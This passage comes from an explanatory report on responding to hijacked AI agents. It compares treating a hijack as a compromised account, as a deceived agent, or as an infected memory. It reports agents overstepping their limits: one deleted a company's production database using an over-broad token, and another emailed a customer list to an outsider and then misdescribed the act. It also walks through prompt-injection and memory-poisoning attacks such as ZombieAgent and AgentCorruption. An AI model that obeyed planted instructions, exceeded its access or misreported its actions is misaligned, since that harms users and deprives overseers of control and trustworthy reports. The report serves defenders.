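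The software company Elastic, for example, used Drift but received no notice that the theft had affected it, according to its update on the incident. It investigated anyway and found that the thief had not touched its Salesforce environment, but that Drift Email had exposed one email account. Elastic would have missed that account if it had waited for a notice. Instead, it assumed the worst and then narrowed that assumption, as the argument recommends.

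### How well the argument fits a hijacked agent

Drift was a case of token theft, not prompt injection. The attacker did not have to fool the chatbot, and could have stolen tokens from a calendar app if its maker had stored them in the same way. Drift is an example of attackers breaching the company that runs an agent or connector, so each part of the argument needs checking separately before it applies to an agent that merely obeyed a malicious document.

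Stolen credentials best fit the claim that whoever steers an agent can do anything its identity is allowed to do. The attacker who stole Drift's tokens could send Salesforce any request the tokens allowed, in bulk, without getting it past a model. An attacker who misdirects an agent has to get requests past the model, which refused Radware's early attempts, and then needs a way to get the results out. What an attacker can do with a poisoned tool depends on where the tool runs.

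A misdirected agent's full reach is therefore the most that an attacker could have achieved. Responders still have good reason to begin by assuming that maximum, because Zenity's tests of AI browsers showed that one email could lead to the loss of a victim's mail, files and several accounts. But even an attacker with stolen tokens can reach only what those tokens grant access to. Google found that the thief in the Drift case could not have opened any Workspace account whose owner had not connected it to Drift. A company that used Drift had to examine its connected accounts, but on this evidence it had no reason to suspect every mailbox.

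The claim that services cannot tell the attacker from the user fits misdirection better than it fits stolen tokens. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens, but investigators later identified many of the thief's requests in the logs. Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses, 18 of which were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They also listed four labels that software had sent with the requests, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The thief deleted the query jobs, but this did not affect the logs.

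Adversa AI describes such activity as nearly indistinguishable from an agent's legitimate behaviour, but its list of warning signs includes a token that turns up at a new network address. A misdirected agent would not show this sign, because it uses its usual token from its usual address. The FBI alert *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (12 September 2025) recommended restricting access by network address. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses should have stopped requests sent through Tor, but it would let through every request from a misdirected agent.

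The point about uncertainty applies to all four routes. A week after its first alert, Salesloft was still wrong about which of its product's connections the thief had used. A deployer whose assistant has just obeyed a malicious document may know even less. In the invented example, the security team would be safer preparing for a thief with a working key until it confirms that the assistant opened none of the three files that contain keys.

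Delay does much more harm in some cases than in others. Switching off a misdirected agent ends the attacker's control of it, even if no credentials are replaced, but someone who has stolen a token can keep using it until it is revoked or expires. The deployer may still need to act quickly after switching the agent off, because a key may have leaked or the agent may have given the attacker separate access, as Atlas did in Zenity's test.

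The Drift incident strongly supports assuming wide exposure at the start. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens only after its discovery on 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. In the meantime, a customer who relied on Salesloft's early statements would have had no reason to check its mail or other connections. Slow notice made this worse, and Kolhe notes that Cloudflare did not hear about the theft until 23 August, three days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked.

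Drift's customers could narrow the assumption afterwards by searching their logs for the addresses and software labels that Google had published. This is harder when the agent was misdirected. The team in the invented example may have to read 140 minutes of requests and judge which ones the employee wanted. If it cannot, it has to keep assuming that everything the assistant could reach is exposed. That assumption causes little disruption for an hour or two, but acting on it indefinitely could mean replacing every secret and warning every customer in the database.

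### What published guidance asks for

The responses to Drift produced the most thorough advice on connected services. The FBI told organisations, whether or not they used Drift, to review all their third-party integrations and rotate the keys, credentials or tokens for each one. Google told customers to search the connected systems for secrets, replace any they found, and check whether the thief had used them. All of this advice assumes that an attacker may hold a credential.

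General guidance on AI incidents takes a different approach. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry framework with editors from companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, recommends containing an incident that involves an agent by disabling the agent's tools, tightening authorisation and checking that the agent has no more privileges than it needs. Its summary places the rotation of keys and tokens later, during eradication and recovery, though its quick-start guide includes revoking leaked keys as part of the response.

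In the framework's sample playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on where the injected instructions came from. If a user typed them, responders suspend the session and a person reviews the prompts. If they came from a web page or another retrieved document, responders filter the document or rank it lower. If they were in the agent's configuration, responders take the agent offline. In each case, the playbook ends with an alert to the security team and a log entry. It has no step for listing what the agent could reach, revoking its tokens or warning the owners of connected services.

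A separate playbook for credentials stolen from a cloud server closely resembles the routine for a compromised account. Responders isolate the server, revoke its credentials, review its permissions, use the logs to work out how much data left, and notify regulators and customers. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore reserves the full routine for cases of credential theft. But one incident can involve both problems. If a planted email leads an agent to a file of keys, a team that follows only the prompt injection playbook will never reach the steps for replacing the keys.

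The framework mentions external connectors only once, in a list of what an organisation should inventory. Its prompt injection playbook has a creation date of April 2024, more than a year before the attacks on assistant connectors, which may explain why connected services get so little attention. Its advice to record which identity acted, which documents the agent retrieved and which tools it called is more useful here, because a responder would need all of these records to narrow an initial assumption of full exposure. Under the framework, responders should also make forensic copies before containing an incident, which could delay a team that wants to cut access at once.

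Vendors who favour the identity view often cite the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks published in December 2025 by OWASP, an open software security community. The list had more than 100 contributors, and its review board included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). Astrix Security's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* argues that three of the top four risks centre on identities, tools and delegated trust. That count includes tool misuse and flaws in third-party components, either of which can do harm without a stolen credential.

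*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as its example of "Agent Goal Hijack" and has a separate entry, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", for leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. An agent that uses its normal permissions to obey a planted email belongs under the first heading, so the list does not by itself support treating every hijack as a compromised account.

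*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates identity abuse with a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. While handing over a task, the assistant leaks the token to a second agent that is supposed to have fewer privileges. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The attacker never sees the token in this example, but revoking it still makes sense because the second agent can use it and should not have it.

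To prevent such cases, Sotiropoulos recommends tying each token to a single workflow, so that it would be of little use to an agent doing something else, and treating an agent's odd behaviour like an insider threat, meaning an employee who misuses legitimate access. Adversa AI links OWASP's two entries by arguing that a goal hijack can do only as much damage as the agent's credentials allow. That is a good reason to limit an agent's permissions in advance, but a weaker one for replacing its credentials afterwards, because a new token with the same scope would let the next planted instruction do just as much damage.

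Advice from the Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre comes closest to combining the two approaches. The centre says that if an incident looks like prompt injection, responders should block the malicious document and add safeguards, such as human approval. If the agent has misused its tools, they should disable the tools or make them read-only, and revoke or rotate the credentials used by its connectors. If data may be exposed, they should disable the connector involved. If a plug-in is suspicious, they should disable it and rotate every key it could have accessed.

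Under the Isle of Man guidance, an incident can belong to more than one of these types. In the invented example, the team would start by blocking the shared document. If the log showed that the assistant had forwarded mail or copied files for the attacker, the team would also replace the assistant's connector tokens, without first proving that anyone had stolen them. This rule is sensible, but it depends on a log good enough to show what the assistant did.

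All of this guidance favours tight permissions and good records, and none of it would leave a leaked key in use. It differs on whether to replace credentials that nobody has shown to be stolen. Google and the FBI would replace them after a breach like Drift, the Isle of Man would do so once an agent has misused its tools, and the Coalition for Secure AI's prompt injection playbook leaves them in place. Neither that playbook nor the Isle of Man guidance includes a step for notifying the owners of other services the hijacked agent could have used.

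## The case for treating it as a deceived agent whose credentials are intact

People who object to the compromised-account approach are thinking of hijacks in which planted instructions misdirect the agent but no credential leaks. *Defending AI Systems*, the Coalition for Secure AI's introduction to its incident framework, contrasts an ordinary data breach with an attack in which someone simply asks a chatbot the right questions, without breaking in. If the agent is a confused deputy, revoking its tokens responds to a credential theft that didn't happen and leaves the planted instructions in place.

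### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored usage statistics for language features in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there.

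Tymshare's billing records were also in the SYSX directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The user had no right to change the billing file but did so without stealing anything. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to specify which to use. The obvious fixes did not work well. Making the compiler refuse every file in SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and making it refuse the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

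Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing records.

When an agent is hijacked, whoever wrote the planted document is in the position of that user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human the agent works for. It recommends tracking both who gave authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. A mailbox belongs in both records, because the agent has permission to use it and strangers can write to it.

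*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an agent that does something its own user lacks permission to do, such as showing an employee everyone's salaries. The invented example would not qualify, since the employee was entitled to read everything the assistant read. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the broader meaning and lists token theft as a separate threat. Revocation addresses token theft, but whether it also addresses deception depends on what happens when the agent gets its access back.

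### What a new token would change

Suppose the security team in the invented example revokes all four connections at 11:20 and the employee reconnects them after lunch. The shared document is still on the drive, so when the employee next asks about its subject, the assistant may read it again and follow the same instructions with its new tokens. The revocation has deprived the employee of the assistant's help for a few hours and barely set back the attacker.

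*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this view. The researchers rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each in two versions that differed only in the reported cause, and ran agents based on five models in both. In the 43 rebuilt cases caused by untrusted instructions, the agents did the reported harm in 0% to 28% of runs, depending on the model. In control runs, which replaced the planted text with neutral text, the rate was at most 1%. The agents had the same access in both versions, so the planted text caused the difference. However, these were short simulated sessions, and they do not show what an attacker could later do with a leaked key.

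Removing one document also leaves the agent vulnerable to the next. Supporters of the objection therefore have to explain the underlying weakness, and they do not all explain it the same way.

### A weakness that may be permanent

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a familiar attack in which someone types a command into something like a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database never interprets it as an instruction.

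A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the model's basic operation lacks. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

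David C would instead limit what a deceived model can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant in the invented example could not have accessed the employee's mailbox while reading the outsider's document. The attack would have failed, but so would many ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to compare a supplier's document with earlier emails.

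Viewing the agent as deceived explains well why replacing its token does not fix it, but gives less support to a relaxed response. David C judges the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is close to the assumption of full exposure made by those who treat the agent as a compromised account.

### Limits on combinations of actions

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes addressing the problem through the agent's permissions. An agent permitted to read confidential files and send outside email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. An ordinary OAuth grant can allow both operations but cannot forbid using them together.

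Muruaga's design sends every tool call through a gateway outside the model. At the start of a session, the system signs a record of the permitted resources and actions, the forbidden combinations, and the user's declared task. The gateway allows an action only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent has a verifiable identity in the chain that leads back to the user.
2. The action is within the session's permissions and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
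3. The action belongs to this task and the current version of the policy.
4. Any high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The audit log is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the declared task.

The gateway forbids certain pairs of action types. If every outcome the organisation wants to prevent requires at least one of these pairs, no series of permitted actions can produce such an outcome, because the gateway refuses whichever action of the pair comes second. Longer forbidden sequences catch an agent that reads a file, copies it somewhere else and then sends the copy. When an agent delegates work, the second agent gets only the permissions that both its own role and the first agent's scope allow, and it inherits every prohibition.

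Muruaga used 949 of the evaluation's 3,154 instances to measure whether agents could still finish legitimate tasks, and another 99 to test chains of delegation. The attack tests included 609 from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack. In these, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on whether a model would have resisted. The gateway reduced the success rate of exfiltration attempts from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of attack, to zero. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, another public benchmark.

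The protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved such actions. Under the strict setting, completion fell most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

The 0% result also depends on several assumptions. The list of forbidden pairs must be complete, and when Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. The gateway must check actions one at a time, and the attacker must not control the gateway. The gateway tracks only the current session, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next. It does little to stop attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4% of those in InjecAgent still worked. All the benchmarks were synthetic.

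Within those limits, the results support the objection. The gateway stopped the thefts by changing which actions the agent could combine, and a fresh token with the old permissions would not have stopped them. After an incident, a responder with such a gateway could add a missing pair and leave the rest of the agent's access alone. Few deployers are likely to have one already, though, and without it the quickest way to prevent a combination is to disconnect one of the services involved.

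### Incidents without an intruder

A further objection is that treating the agent as a compromised identity may send the incident to the wrong team. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a post by a vendor of AI governance software, argues that most agent incidents involve no intruder. In these cases, the agent used its own credentials to do something its configuration allowed. A threat-hunting team would spend its first hours looking for a nonexistent intruder and would find nothing to eradicate. The person who owns the agent and its permissions could fix the problem sooner.

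PocketOS, which makes rental management software, had an incident of this kind in April 2026. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage after an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live data. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and tried to solve it alone. It found an API token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad control over the company's cloud hosting.

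Wang and colleagues provide the strongest numbers for this argument. Of the 72 incidents in their collection that caused harm outside a test, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injections. A security team that learned about agents mainly from published research would therefore expect the wrong kind of incident.

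A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), shows a more even split. It contains 487 public records, including 87 cases of real harm without an adversary and 92 from attacks in the wild. The closest match to Wang's cases is the group in which a generative AI system took the harmful action itself. Of the 81 harmful records in that group, 34 had no adversary and 44 were attacks. Wang and colleagues put 10 attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, but that explains only part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what people publish and cannot show how often agents fail. It is therefore uncertain whether most cases are accidents, but both catalogues contain too many accidents for a responder to assume an attacker.

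This argument concerns accidents rather than hijacks, so it applies mainly to the first hour, when responders know only that an agent did something strange. Kovrr also stretches the category by including "a retrieved document that redirected it" among its causes. If someone planted the document, there is an attacker, who may have sent it to other people too. Credentials can also need attention when there is no intruder. PocketOS needed to replace or restrict an overly powerful token that no one had stolen.

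### A response limited to the session

All three objections support a narrower response. Responders stop the session in which the agent misbehaved, remove the content that misled it, limit the tools it can use, and review what it did during that session. Other users keep working, and other connections stay in place.

*AI Incident Response*, a playbook by Wise published by Zenity, describes one way to do this. If a control blocked the planted instruction and no tool call followed, responders quarantine the document and leave the agent running. If the agent took an unauthorised action, they suspend the session, revoke only the credentials it used and disable the affected tool. They might switch off refunds, for example, or limit the agent to analysis and recommendations.

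For the review, responders compare each tool call with the task the user set, then check the connected service's own logs to see whether the call succeeded. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells them to ask whether the assistant changed any records, permissions or configurations. They should not rely on the agent's account. In an illustrative case in the playbook, an agent emails a customer list to an outsider and then describes the action as routine formatting.

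Wise would test variations of the attack, then restore the tool with a narrower scope and human approval for outside messages. Wang and colleagues found that none of their five models caused harm when a user had to confirm actions. But their simulated user approved only what the task required, and a busy employee may be less careful.

Wise widens the response if the agent used a shared account, if a connector is compromised or has too many permissions, if the agent's memory may hold injected instructions, or if actions are waiting to run after the session ends. Many agents will meet at least one of these conditions. The assistant in the invented example could write to a mailbox, a drive and 30 repositories, which is arguably too much access for summarising documents. The team could start with the session but would probably have to go further within minutes.

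### What responders do not know at the start

The main objection is that nobody can know at 11:20 that the credentials are intact. The attacker could already have a key from one of the three forgotten files, even if the assistant's own tokens are safe with the broker.

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes such a scenario. An agent that handles support tickets reads a planted instruction and posts the authentication tokens stored in a production database to a public comment thread. It uses its own account and approved tools, and its own credentials never leave the vault. The scenario is based on a real flaw in a database tool downloaded more than 100,000 times. AgentFlayer had shown in 2025 that an assistant could find and leak keys in the same way.

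Responders also have to find the harmful content before they can remove it. The assistant may have read hundreds of emails and files that morning, and the harmful one may be invisible to a human reader. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers agents with hidden malicious behaviour, recommends revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic first, because those steps work before the cause is known.

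The critics' argument is stronger when the team has good evidence that nothing leaked. If the log shows that the assistant never opened the three files or any other secret, and the broker kept its tokens inaccessible to the model, replacing those tokens achieves little. The problems to fix are then the document and the assistant's excessive permissions. Without such a log, the team can't safely limit its response to the session.

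An attacker can steal or damage data even when the token is intact. If the assistant forwarded 500 emails, the attacker still has them whether the team revokes the assistant's access or quarantines the document. In another of Park's scenarios, a planted support ticket makes an agent encrypt all customers' email addresses so that only the attacker can read them. Kovrr recommends recording in advance which of an agent's actions people can undo. For example, they can usually restore a changed database row but cannot recall an email.

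## The case for treating it as an infection of the agent's memory and settings

Some researchers would treat a hijacked agent much like an employee's laptop infected with malware. The support team wipes the laptop and reinstalls everything from a trusted copy, because malware left on the machine could capture a new password too. Many agents keep notes between conversations, and once an attacker has got an instruction into those notes, it stays there even if someone deletes the document that carried it. Replacing the agent's credentials would then give new access to an agent that is still compromised.

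### Promptware

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) make this argument at length in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They define promptware as text, images or audio that an attacker designs to work like malware by exploiting an application's language model and permissions. They divide an attack into seven stages, in which the attacker gets an instruction in front of the model, overcomes its training to refuse, finds out what the application can reach, makes the instruction persist, sends new orders, spreads the attack to other systems and does the damage. Real attacks often skip some stages. Brodt and colleagues complain that defenders concentrate on the first two, as if a good enough filter would solve the problem.

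Persistence matters most to a responder who is about to reconnect an agent, and it takes two forms. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instruction sits in an email, document or calendar invitation and takes effect only when the agent retrieves it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction is in the agent's own long-term memory, which the application adds to every conversation. People who regard the agent as deceived would recommend removing the document, which deals with the first form but not the second.

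Retrieval-independent persistence guarantees that the model will read the instruction again, but the model may still refuse to follow it. Brodt and colleagues go too far when they write that it guarantees the instruction will take effect again, since they themselves list unpredictable outcomes as a feature of prompt injection.

They also classify 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Going by their case-by-case labels, 17 involved some form of persistence. In nine of these, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the instruction was only stored in something the agent might retrieve. In six, it reached the agent's memory or settings. The other two used a code repository and a single long session. The claim that agents need disinfecting therefore rests on six of the 36 cases, all of them researchers' demonstrations. In the first case where they report a real financial loss,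 in November 2024, someone persuaded a cryptocurrency agent to hand over $47,000, and the attack left nothing behind in the agent.

### Where instructions can remain

Long-term memory is the obvious place to look for an infection, but an agent may also save summaries of old conversations and read them at the start of new ones. Configuration files control its behavior, and a coding agent often reads one from the project it is working on. Skills are packaged instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. The model also reads each tool's description to determine how to use it. Scheduled tasks start the agent without a user's request.

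*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds start-up files, plug-ins and event hooks, which run automatically when a specified event occurs. According to the paper, replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill. The paper also distinguishes a planted rule from its trigger. A rule can lie idle until a certain topic comes up or a certain connector is present, so an agent that has behaved well for a month may still carry one. The person who triggers the rule need not be the person who planted it.

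An attacker has already used one of these places outside a laboratory. In 2025 Amazon disclosed an "unapproved code modification" in its Amazon Q plug-in for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. According to Information Security Buzz, the change contained a prompt instructing the AI assistant to erase local files and cloud resources, though it caused no data theft or outages. Because the prompt was part of the plug-in, a developer who replaced every cloud key but kept that version would have given the new keys to an assistant with the same destructive instructions.

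### ZombieAgent and AgentCorruption

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a demonstration on ChatGPT. A user shared a file with the assistant, and instructions in the file made it add two rules to its long-term memory. The first rule was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. Both rules still applied when the user opened a new chat.

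OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors apart. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use its memory there, presumably so that a malicious email could not change the memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory before using a connector, and a file the user shared directly could still change the memory.

The attack had several parts, which would have made it harder for a responder to remove. Deleting the email would have left the rule in place, and the attacker could have sent another email with the same subject line. Even if the responder had also deleted the rule, the file could have planted it again the next time someone shared it. Radware also altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This kind of attack needs no stolen credential and sends no data out, so a team looking only for those signs would miss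 it.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware (2026) announced the findings on 8 January. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent could open. This would make it harder to get data out, but would not by itself delete a rule already saved in the agent's memory.

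Memory stayed a target in the months that followed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of the four ways separate research teams broke AI agents over about ten days in July.

Zenity's *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on 8 October, went further by showing that attackers could change the memories of agents they had never talked to. The researchers built a simple agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents in Amazon's cloud. In a chat, they persuaded the agent to hand over the temporary credentials for its role, the set of permissions it runs under. Those credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer.

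The role that AWS attached by default covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. With it, the researchers could read private conversations, retrieve API keys, and edit other agents' conversation history and long-term memory. They planted entries that told those agents to fetch a page the attacker controlled before each answer and follow the instructions on it. The attacker could therefore change the instructions at any time without editing the memory again. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes how the planted entries kept the agents forwarding conversations to the attacker, and would have done so even after someone isolated the first agent.

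Cornelißen notes that poisoned memory remains after the stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours. The agents with altered memories had also never read a malicious document. The original injection took place in a chat with a different agent, so a responder who searched the affected agents' conversations would not have found it.

AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. It closed Zenity's first report as "informative", and a spokesperson told journalists that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had separately criticised the role that AgentCore's setup toolkit created automatically, because the role gave access to other agents' memory. AWS's own security guidance recommends a stricter default, in which an agent can reach another partition of memory only if someone explicitly grants access.

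Zenity reported the role's breadth on 12 January 2026 and found it unchanged on 22 June. On 29 September, it found that AWS had made the role much narrower. The role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or reach the secrets store.

No one has reported a victim of either attack, and Spcnet.it knew of no real-world use of AgentCorruption. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which grades laboratory results separately from incidents, lists the persistence of an agent's stored state as something that has happened in real operations. Up to 5 August 2026, it found no public case of the full sequence it describes, in which a dormant instruction spreads widely and then triggers destruction on many systems at once.

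This is good evidence that attackers can leave something behind, but weak evidence of how often they do. It matters most for agents that can change their own memory or settings. If an agent starts each job from a fixed configuration and keeps no notes, an attacker can persist only in the documents and services the agent works with.

### Cleaning the agent

The team begins the cleanup by listing every place the agent can write to and later read from. If an attacker may have had the agent's credentials, the list should include every place those credentials could be used to change. The team then compares each place with a copy it has reason to trust and rebuilds whatever it cannot verify.

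| Place | Trusted copy | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-term memory** | An export from before the hijack, if anyone made one | Clear it and re-enter only what the user confirms |
| **Saved summaries** | The original conversations | Delete them and summarise the older conversations again |
| **Configuration and start-up files** | The version in the deployment system | Reinstall that version |
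| **Skills and plug-ins** | The publisher's verified release | Remove them, then install a fixed version |
| **Tool descriptions** | The text that someone approved when connecting the tool | Disconnect the tool if the text has changed without explanation |
| **Scheduled tasks** | The owner's own list | Delete them all and recreate those the owner recognises |
| **Connected files, mail and code** | The service's version history | Restore the earlier version |

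The team should block the old credentials first, then clean the agent, and issue new credentials last. AgentCorruption used stolen credentials to edit memories directly, and an attacker with the same access could undo a cleanup within minutes. The team should also save a copy of the memory before clearing it, since investigators will need one.

Deleting only the visible instruction is risky because there may be others, as in ZombieAgent. Radware wrote its instructions to look legitimate, so a person skimming a list of saved preferences could easily miss them. The model may also have paraphrased the instruction in a summary, where a search for the original text will not find it.

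Clearing the memory may not be enough for an agent that can run code. In some of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, a planted instruction got the agent to run a program that installed ordinary malware on its machine. The attacker then no longer needed the language model. The team would have to wipe that machine, as it would an infected laptop.

Other agents may need checking too. Eight of the 21 cases from 2025 and 2026 in the same collection involved some spread beyond the starting point. In an earlier case, the Morris II worm of 2024 made email assistants copy its malicious instructions into the messages they sent, where other people's assistants could read them.

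The team should remove suspect tools from the agent until someone has examined them. It can pin the rest to a fixed version so that an update cannot change their code or descriptions unnoticed. Users who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious one. Pinning after an incident helps only if the pinned version is clean.

### The cleanup in the invented example

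Suppose the assistant in the invented example also had a long-term memory. It could write to every connected service except the customer database, so it cannot have planted anything in that database.

After blocking the agent's access at 11:20, the security team looks for everything that changed since 09:00. The repositories are the easiest to check because they timestamp each change and can reverse it. On the drive, the team restores the earlier version of any file that the employee did not edit. In the mailbox, it looks for new forwarding rules, drafts and sent messages. The sent messages matter even if they contain no company data, because a colleague's assistant may have read them.

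The memory might hold 60 entries, four of them dated after 09:00. One of the four is an instruction to check a certain project folder before answering questions about invoices. That folder contains the outsider's document, though the entry looks like an ordinary preference.

Clearing all 60 entries and having the employee re-enter the dozen that are still useful is safer than deleting only those four. The assistant may also have reworded an older entry, and the document it opened at 09:00 is only the earliest malicious content that anyone has found. Clearing and re-entering might take half an hour. It would take much more work for a customer service agent with notes on thousands of people, so its owner would have more reason to check entries individually.

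### Deciding when to reconnect it

The team should test a rebuilt agent before giving it real data. They connect it to a test mailbox and drive with invented contents, some of which include what Brodt and colleagues call canary tokens. These are unique strings that reveal when someone reads or sends the data around them. A token could be a fake API key that raises an alert when anyone tries it, or a fake customer address that should never receive mail.

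The team then gives the agent its ordinary work. The agent fails the trial if it sends out marked data, opens an address the task did not require, or saves anything to memory that the user did not ask it to remember. The trial should cover several conversations, because instructions in memory are meant to take effect in later ones.

A single clean session is weak evidence that the agent is no longer infected. If a planted instruction takes effect in one session out of ten, there is still about a 12% chance that it will have no effect in 20 sessions (0.9 to the power of 20). The team would need to run 44 sessions to bring that chance below 1%. Software can run that many overnight, but no number of sessions will reveal an instruction whose trigger never comes up in them.

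Canary tokens also miss some attacks. An attacker who collects a fake key but never tries it triggers no alert. If the data leaves from the provider's own servers, as it did in Radware's tests, the deployer may not notice. Marking the data doesn't expose an instruction that makes the agent give bad advice.

Once the agent passes, the team reconnects real services one at a time, with read-only permission, and repeats some of the trial after each. The repeat tests matter because an infection may have no visible effect until a particular service is connected. ZombieAgent's first rule told ChatGPT to read an email, so with no mailbox connected, ChatGPT would have had no instructions to follow and could have passed every test. Reconnecting everything at once would also have made it harder to tell which service had brought the problem back.

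An agent with read-only access can still do harm. ShadowLeak needed only a readable mailbox and a way to open web pages, so the agent should not be able to browse the web or send messages during this stage. Permission to write comes last. Brodt and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each write to memory, which slows the user somewhat and still depends on them noticing a bad entry.

In the invented example, the agent might regain access first to the drive, without the outsider's document, and then to the repositories, the mailbox and the customer database. The employee could have a useful assistant again within a day or two, though it might not be able to send email for a week.

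### What the team may be unable to check

All of this assumes that the team can see what the agent has stored and knows what it should look like. Unlike a code repository, an agent's memory often has no version history. The team may see 60 entries and be unable to tell which ones the assistant altered that morning. A backup helps only if it predates the infection, and the team may not know when the infection began. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an ordinary restore can bring the dormant instruction back.

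Some products avoid the problem by regularly deleting the agent's state. Brodt and colleagues describe a defence that repeatedly resets the agent's running environment and changes its storage keys, so nothing an attacker plants there lasts long. They rate it as hard to deploy and disruptive for users, who lose continuity between sessions.

A hosted product may show the deployer only part of what it stores. A settings page might list saved memories but not the summaries or search indexes that the provider builds from old conversations. The deployer can switch the memory off, ask the provider to clear everything, or open a new account and reconnect the services there. A new account leaves the old memory behind, but any file, skill or scheduled task the employee carries over could still contain the malicious instruction.

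## How far the hijacked agent could reach

Even with a clean assistant, the security team in the invented example still has 140 minutes to account for. Which secrets it should replace and whom it should warn depend on what the attacker may have obtained. People who treat the agent as a compromised account would assume that the attacker obtained everything the agent could open, while people who see a deceived agent would count only what the records show it opened. For a mailbox of 40,000 messages, the first group would count all 40,000 and the second might count a few dozen.

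### Reach, touched and left

A hijacked agent's reach is everything it could have read or done, whether or not it did. The agent touched whatever it actually read, changed or created within that reach. Some of what it touched may also have left, meaning it moved to a place the attacker can read. The assistant in the invented example could reach all 40,000 messages, but it might have opened 300 and forwarded 20.

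An agent usually sees data from more items than it opens. When it searches a mailbox, for example, the results often show the subject and first few words of each message, including those it never opens. A service may log the search without logging the results.

Responders can use an agent's configuration to work out what it could reach, even if they have no record of the incident. They need logs to find out what it accessed, and they also need evidence of where the data went to find out what left. In the first hour they may know only what the agent could reach, so the main dispute is over what would justify narrowing the scope of the incident to less than that.

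### Calculating the reach of one connector

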